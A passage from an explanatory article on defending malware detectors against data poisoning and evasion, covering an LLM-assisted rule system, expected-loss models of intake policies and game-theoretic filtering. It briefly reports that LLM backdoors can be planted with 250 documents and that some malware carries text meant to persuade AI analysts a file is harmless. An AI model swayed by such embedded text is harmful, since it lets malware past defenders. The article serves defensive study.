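| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 98.2% |

Trident did slightly better than decision trees that received new labels every month, although it received no labels after the first month. This is an advantage for a team worried about poisoning, because inspecting about 11,000 files once is easier than continuously checking new ones, and people can read Trident's rules.

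The test files date from 2019 and 2020, so the language model's training data may have included information about some of them. To check whether this mattered, the researchers wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from the same year. The rules caught 93.9 percent, close to the 94.2 percent that rules alone had caught in the main test, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their success. The check does not show that the rules would keep working for a year, because the samples used to write and test them came from the same period and the researchers could not collect new benign files.

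### Can attackers get around Trident?

Saul and colleagues tested Trident against the ordinary drift of malware over time, but not against an attacker trying to evade it. They argue that behaviour is harder to disguise than a file's contents, because ransomware has to encrypt files no matter what it looks like. In 11 of the 12 months, the rules missed fewer samples from new malware families than the decision trees did, which fits that argument.

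However, malware can detect that it is running in an isolated environment and do nothing suspicious there. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short reports, either for this reason or because it had crashed. The vote may not correct such a miss. If no rule matches, the rules vote benign, and the language model, which reads the same uninformative report, will probably vote benign too. These two votes outvote the decision trees, even if the trees classify the file as malicious with complete confidence, so the report is a weak point much like Gmail's file-type check.

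Saul and colleagues did not study poisoning, but it could also damage the rules. They discarded any rule that matched even one benign program, so an attacker who got a single program with many suspicious behaviours into the benign set could remove every rule that matched it. The program could even be correctly labelled as benign, if it did suspicious things for harmless reasons. To prevent this, a team could keep rules that match a few benign programs, though this would cause more false alarms, or it could accept benign programs only from sources it trusts.

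The language model's training data are another risk. Developers collect much of this text from the internet, where anyone can publish, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in the models they trained. A security team cannot inspect that text and has to rely on the model's developer to do so. Some malware now also contains text meant to persuade AI analysts that the file is harmless.

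## How should a team decide how much data to admit?

A team can estimate the yearly cost of each intake policy and choose the cheapest. Some inputs to these estimates will be little better than guesses, so the team should also work out how much each one could change before another policy became cheaper.

### An expected-loss calculation

Under a restriction r, the expected loss in a year is

L(r) = q · s_p(r) · D_p + n · s_e(r) · D_e + C(r).

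In the first term, which covers poisoning, q is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt that year, s_p(r) is the chance that it succeeds under the restriction, and D_p is the damage if it does. In the second, which covers evasion, n is the number of disguised malicious files that attackers send, s_e(r) is the share that get through, and D_e is the average damage from each. C(r) is the cost of false alarms and analysts' time. Damage from a backdoor belongs in D_p, so that the team does not count it again as evasion.

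Suppose a vendor expects a 10 percent chance of a poisoning attempt, which would cause $20 million in damage if it succeeded. The vendor also expects 200 evasion attempts, each of which would cause $50,000 in damage if it succeeded. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Policy | Poisoning success | Evasion success | Poisoning loss | Evasion loss | False alarms and analysts | Total |
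|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open intake | 50% | 25% | $1.0m | $2.5m | $0.8m | $4.3m |
| Trusted sources only | 5% | 40% | $0.1m | $4.0m | $0.6m | $4.7m |
| Outside data after independent labelling | 15% | 20% | $0.3m | $2.0m | $1.6m | $3.9m |

Independent labelling takes the most analyst time but leaves the detector least vulnerable to evasion, because the detector learns from disguised malware with mostly correct labels. Open intake admits the same files with more wrong labels, and trusted sources supply few disguised files.

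The formula omits ordinary new malware that a detector misses because its training data are old or narrow, so a team considering a long waiting period or a frozen model should add a term for it.

### Estimates that would reverse the choice

The vendor needs only a rough estimate of the chance of a poisoning attempt, because independent labelling remains the cheapest policy for any value between about 4 and 50 percent. Below that range open intake is cheaper, and above it the vendor should accept only trusted sources. Trusted sources would also be the cheapest option if there were fewer than 120 evasion attempts a year instead of 200.

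The choice is much more sensitive to how well the labelling works than to q. If 25 percent of disguised files got through under the third policy instead of 20 percent, its total would rise to $4.4 million and open intake would be cheaper. In Košťál and Jureček's simulation, labelling errors caused changes of more than five percentage points. This vendor would therefore learn more from measuring evasion after labelling than from refining its estimate of q.

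A team can also compare policies without putting a price on damage. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting designs on a graph with one axis for each goal, such as accuracy and robustness. A design is inefficient if another does better on one goal without doing worse on any other. The remaining designs form the *Pareto front*, where improving on one goal means doing worse on another.

In the example, open intake is inefficient at limiting poisoning and evasion because independent labelling does better on both. Its only advantage is a lower running cost. The other two policies are both on the Pareto front, meaning that no alternative improves on them for one goal without doing worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues say that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off, so organisations have to decide what to prioritise. They deliberately leave how to make that decision out of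 their taxonomy, and they set no acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application.

### Attackers respond to the policy

The calculation so far treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers will try poisoning more often if it is likely to work. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, model this for cars that jointly train a detector of falsified safety messages. The attacker controls some of the cars and can poison their data. The defender can spend resources on a filter that relabels or removes suspicious samples.

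Suppose poisoning is worthwhile against an unfiltered detector but not against a filtered one. If the defender always filters, the attacker gives up. The defender can then save money by dropping the filter, at which point the attacker returns. Neither side has a fixed choice that it would want to keep, so in equilibrium each acts only some of the time. The attacker attacks with probability

c_D / (r_A − r_D),

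where c_D is the cost of the defence, and r_A and r_D are the attack's success rates without and with it. Costs and success rates share one scale, so a cost of 0.12 is equivalent to 12 percentage points of attack success. If a filter costs 0.12 and cuts success from 80 to 20 percent, the attacker attacks 20 percent of the time. If the filter cost half as much, the attack rate would fall to 10 percent, because the defender would find it worth using against rarer attacks.

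A vendor that sees little poisoning with a strict filter therefore can't assume it would see as little without one. In the invented example, open intake would cost $5.3 million instead of $4.3 million if it doubled the chance of an attempt to 20 percent.

Sagduyu and colleagues left accuracy on clean data out of the defender's payoff because their filter barely affected it. They also left out any increase in evasion from discarding genuine attacks. Their model explains why attack rates depend on policy, but a team would have to add both effects before using it to choose a filter.

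### A random filter can do better than a fixed one

A team that removes samples far from the centre of their class has to choose the cut-off distance. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that no fixed distance is likely to be an equilibrium. An attacker who knows the cut-off puts the poison just inside it, where it does the most harm. The team can remove that poison by tightening the filter slightly, so the attacker moves the poison closer to the centre. Eventually, tightening the filter does more harm by removing genuine data than good by removing poison. The team then does better by loosening the filter, and the attacker moves the poison back out.

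The team can break this cycle by choosing between several cut-offs at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that poison surviving the filter does 12 units of harm if it is near a loose cut-off and 6 if it is near a strict one. Losing genuine data does 1 unit of harm with the loose filter and 3 with the strict one.

| Team's choice | Attacker's best position | Expected harm from poison | Cost of lost genuine data | Total |
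|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always loose | Near the loose cut-off | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Always strict | Near the strict cut-off | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Each half the time | Either | 6 | 2 | 8 |

When the team chooses between the filters at random, poison near the loose cut-off survives only half the time, so its expected harm is 6, the same as for poison near the strict cut-off. This limits the attacker to the harm possible under the strict filter, while the team keeps more of its genuine data on average. If the team used the loose filter more than half the time, the attacker could do more harm by placing poison near the loose cut-off.

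Ou and Samavi tested the idea on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20 percent of the training data. Their algorithm first chose two filters, one removing 5.8 percent of the data and the other 15.7 percent, and the team used each about half the time. Under the strongest attack, the spam classifier was right 85.6 percent of the time. Using three filters raised this to 86.1 percent, and adding more made little difference. Both accuracies were higher than with any fixed filter they tried.

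The experiment was small and used only one dataset and one type of model. The researchers estimated the harm from poisoning and the effect of losing data from their own tests with fixed filters, whereas a real team would have to estimate both before an attack. The random filter also depends on the attacker not learning which cut-off the team has drawn, though the attacker may know the probabilities.

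Randomness can help with detection thresholds as well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who weighs missed attacks against false alarms, and an attacker who weighs the profit from an attack against the penalty for being caught. In this model, the defender must randomise between a small number of thresholds, and the attacker imitates only the most profitable kinds of normal behaviour. Dritsoula et al. argue that models in which every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender are too pessimistic, since real attackers also have losses of their own.

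Data collection usually continues for many rounds, which changes both sides' incentives. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a team that resets its filter's cut-off each round and an attacker who knows the previous cut-off. Filtering is worthwhile only until losing honest data does as much harm as the remaining poison. In a single round, both sides act aggressively, although both would gain from restraint. Over an indefinite number of rounds, the team can punish aggressive poisoning with a stricter filter, so both sides can remain restrained. This strategy seems less applicable to malware feeds, where many unrelated attackers contribute and a stricter filter punishes all of them.

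### When attackers can try again

Randomness has a serious drawback if an attacker can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a random classifier may eventually make a mistake on a sample it usually gets right. If it catches a file with probability p on each attempt, it catches the file on all N attempts with probability p^N. At 90 percent per attempt, an attacker who submits the same file 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting it through at least once, whereas a detector without randomness would give the same answer every time.

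Lucas and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers. Fixing the random choices in three published defences left most of their resistance intact, which suggests that most of it came from other parts of the defences. The largest loss was in a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88 to 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised it to 83 percent. Lucas and colleagues also argue that defences without randomness are easier to test.

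A team that filters training data at random can draw the cut-off once per retraining instead of once per file, which gives attackers fewer chances. But a patient poisoner still gets a new chance at each retraining. If the poison has a 50 percent chance of passing each draw, it has a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one of five monthly versions. If one compromised version is enough for the attacker, the average loss in Ou and Samavi's model understates the danger.

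### A test that a team can run

A team can estimate the two success rates in the formula by attacking its own detector in a laboratory.

1. **Put the data in time order.** The team trains on older files and tests on newer ones, with a realistic share of malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that mistakes in these two respects commonly inflate published results, which include F1 scores as high as 99 percent for Android malware. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining, so one test period is not enough.

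2. **Hold back trusted data.** Analysts check these labels by hand, and nobody uses the files for training or for adjusting the filter. The set should include unusual legitimate programs and disguised malware, which filters tend to discard.

3. **Train with several levels of restriction.** The team might compare no filter, filters that remove 5, 10 and 20 percent of the data, and trusted sources only. It sets every detector to the same false positive rate. For each filter, it should also train a detector after removing the same number of files at random, to separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing particular kinds.

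4. **Poison each version with the filter in mind.** Koh and colleagues raised the error rate of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent with 3 percent poison designed to pass such filters. The team should also plant backdoors with patterns it knows and check malware that carries them.

5. **Try to evade each version.** An attacker with full knowledge of the detector gives the worst case, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, consider particularly helpful for evaluating defences even though real attackers may know less. The team should test a less informed attacker too, since using only the worst case would overstate the expected loss.

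6. **Keep an earlier model and its training data.** Before each release, the team compares the new detector with the previous one on the trusted files. If it later finds poison, it can return to the earlier detector. It also needs the earlier data, because retraining on the poisoned collection could recreate the problem.

The fifth step should include simple tricks as well as sophisticated attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, and there was no sign that they had calculated the best possible change.

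Passing these tests would not prove that a detector is safe. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack, and a proof that poisoning aimed at a particular group of samples can be impossible to defend against. They still consider adversarial testing useful because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack more effort than it is worth. But they say that organisations facing high stakes may need other safeguards too.

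### Should a team pay for a robust model?

Some of those safeguards have nothing to do with machine learning. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before training the model itself to resist attack. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary data.

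Their calculation compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. Attacks make up a share p of all samples. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked samples as on others. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

z = A · p.

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of samples are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. But a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the same calculation gives

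z = k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p).

With k = 10, the robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. A team can estimate p by having analysts check a random sample of the detector's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If they check 3,000 and recognise no attacks, the team can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 percent of the total.

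Raff and colleagues think evasion by attackers with partial or little knowledge is a realistic threat to the average company, but that poisoning is unrealistic or impractical. Against poisoning, they suggest digitally signing each training sample together with its label, so that nobody can alter either unnoticed, and returning to older data after an attack. Against evasion, they suggest limiting who can query the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that attacks stop working.

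Cinà and colleagues take the threat of poisoning more seriously. They cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's greatest concern about machine learning, and report that attackers already use it. Their examples include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from users, and an attempt to manipulate Google's image search with wrongly labelled pictures. These cases show that people will poison systems that learn from the public, but they are weak evidence about malware detectors.

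Raff and colleagues themselves accept that some organisations need robust models because their attackers have the resources or incentives to persist. They name governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also conclude that robust machine learning was one of the only viable remedies for the Cylance bypass. Home users can buy an antivirus product, so an attacker can obtain a copy and study it.

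The advice on poisoning is less convincing for malware vendors than for the average company. A digital signature protects a file after the vendor has collected it, but malware writers control their files before that. A file with a clean-label backdoor would be correctly labeled and receive a valid signature. Returning to older data would still help if the vendor noticed the attack.

The disagreement affects how much data a team should admit. If poisoning is as rare as Raff and colleagues believe, evasion accounts for most of the avoidable loss, and a vendor has good reason to relax restrictions that keep out disguised malware. In the invented example, open intake has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a poisoning attempt is below about 4 percent and relaxing the restrictions does not attract more attempts.
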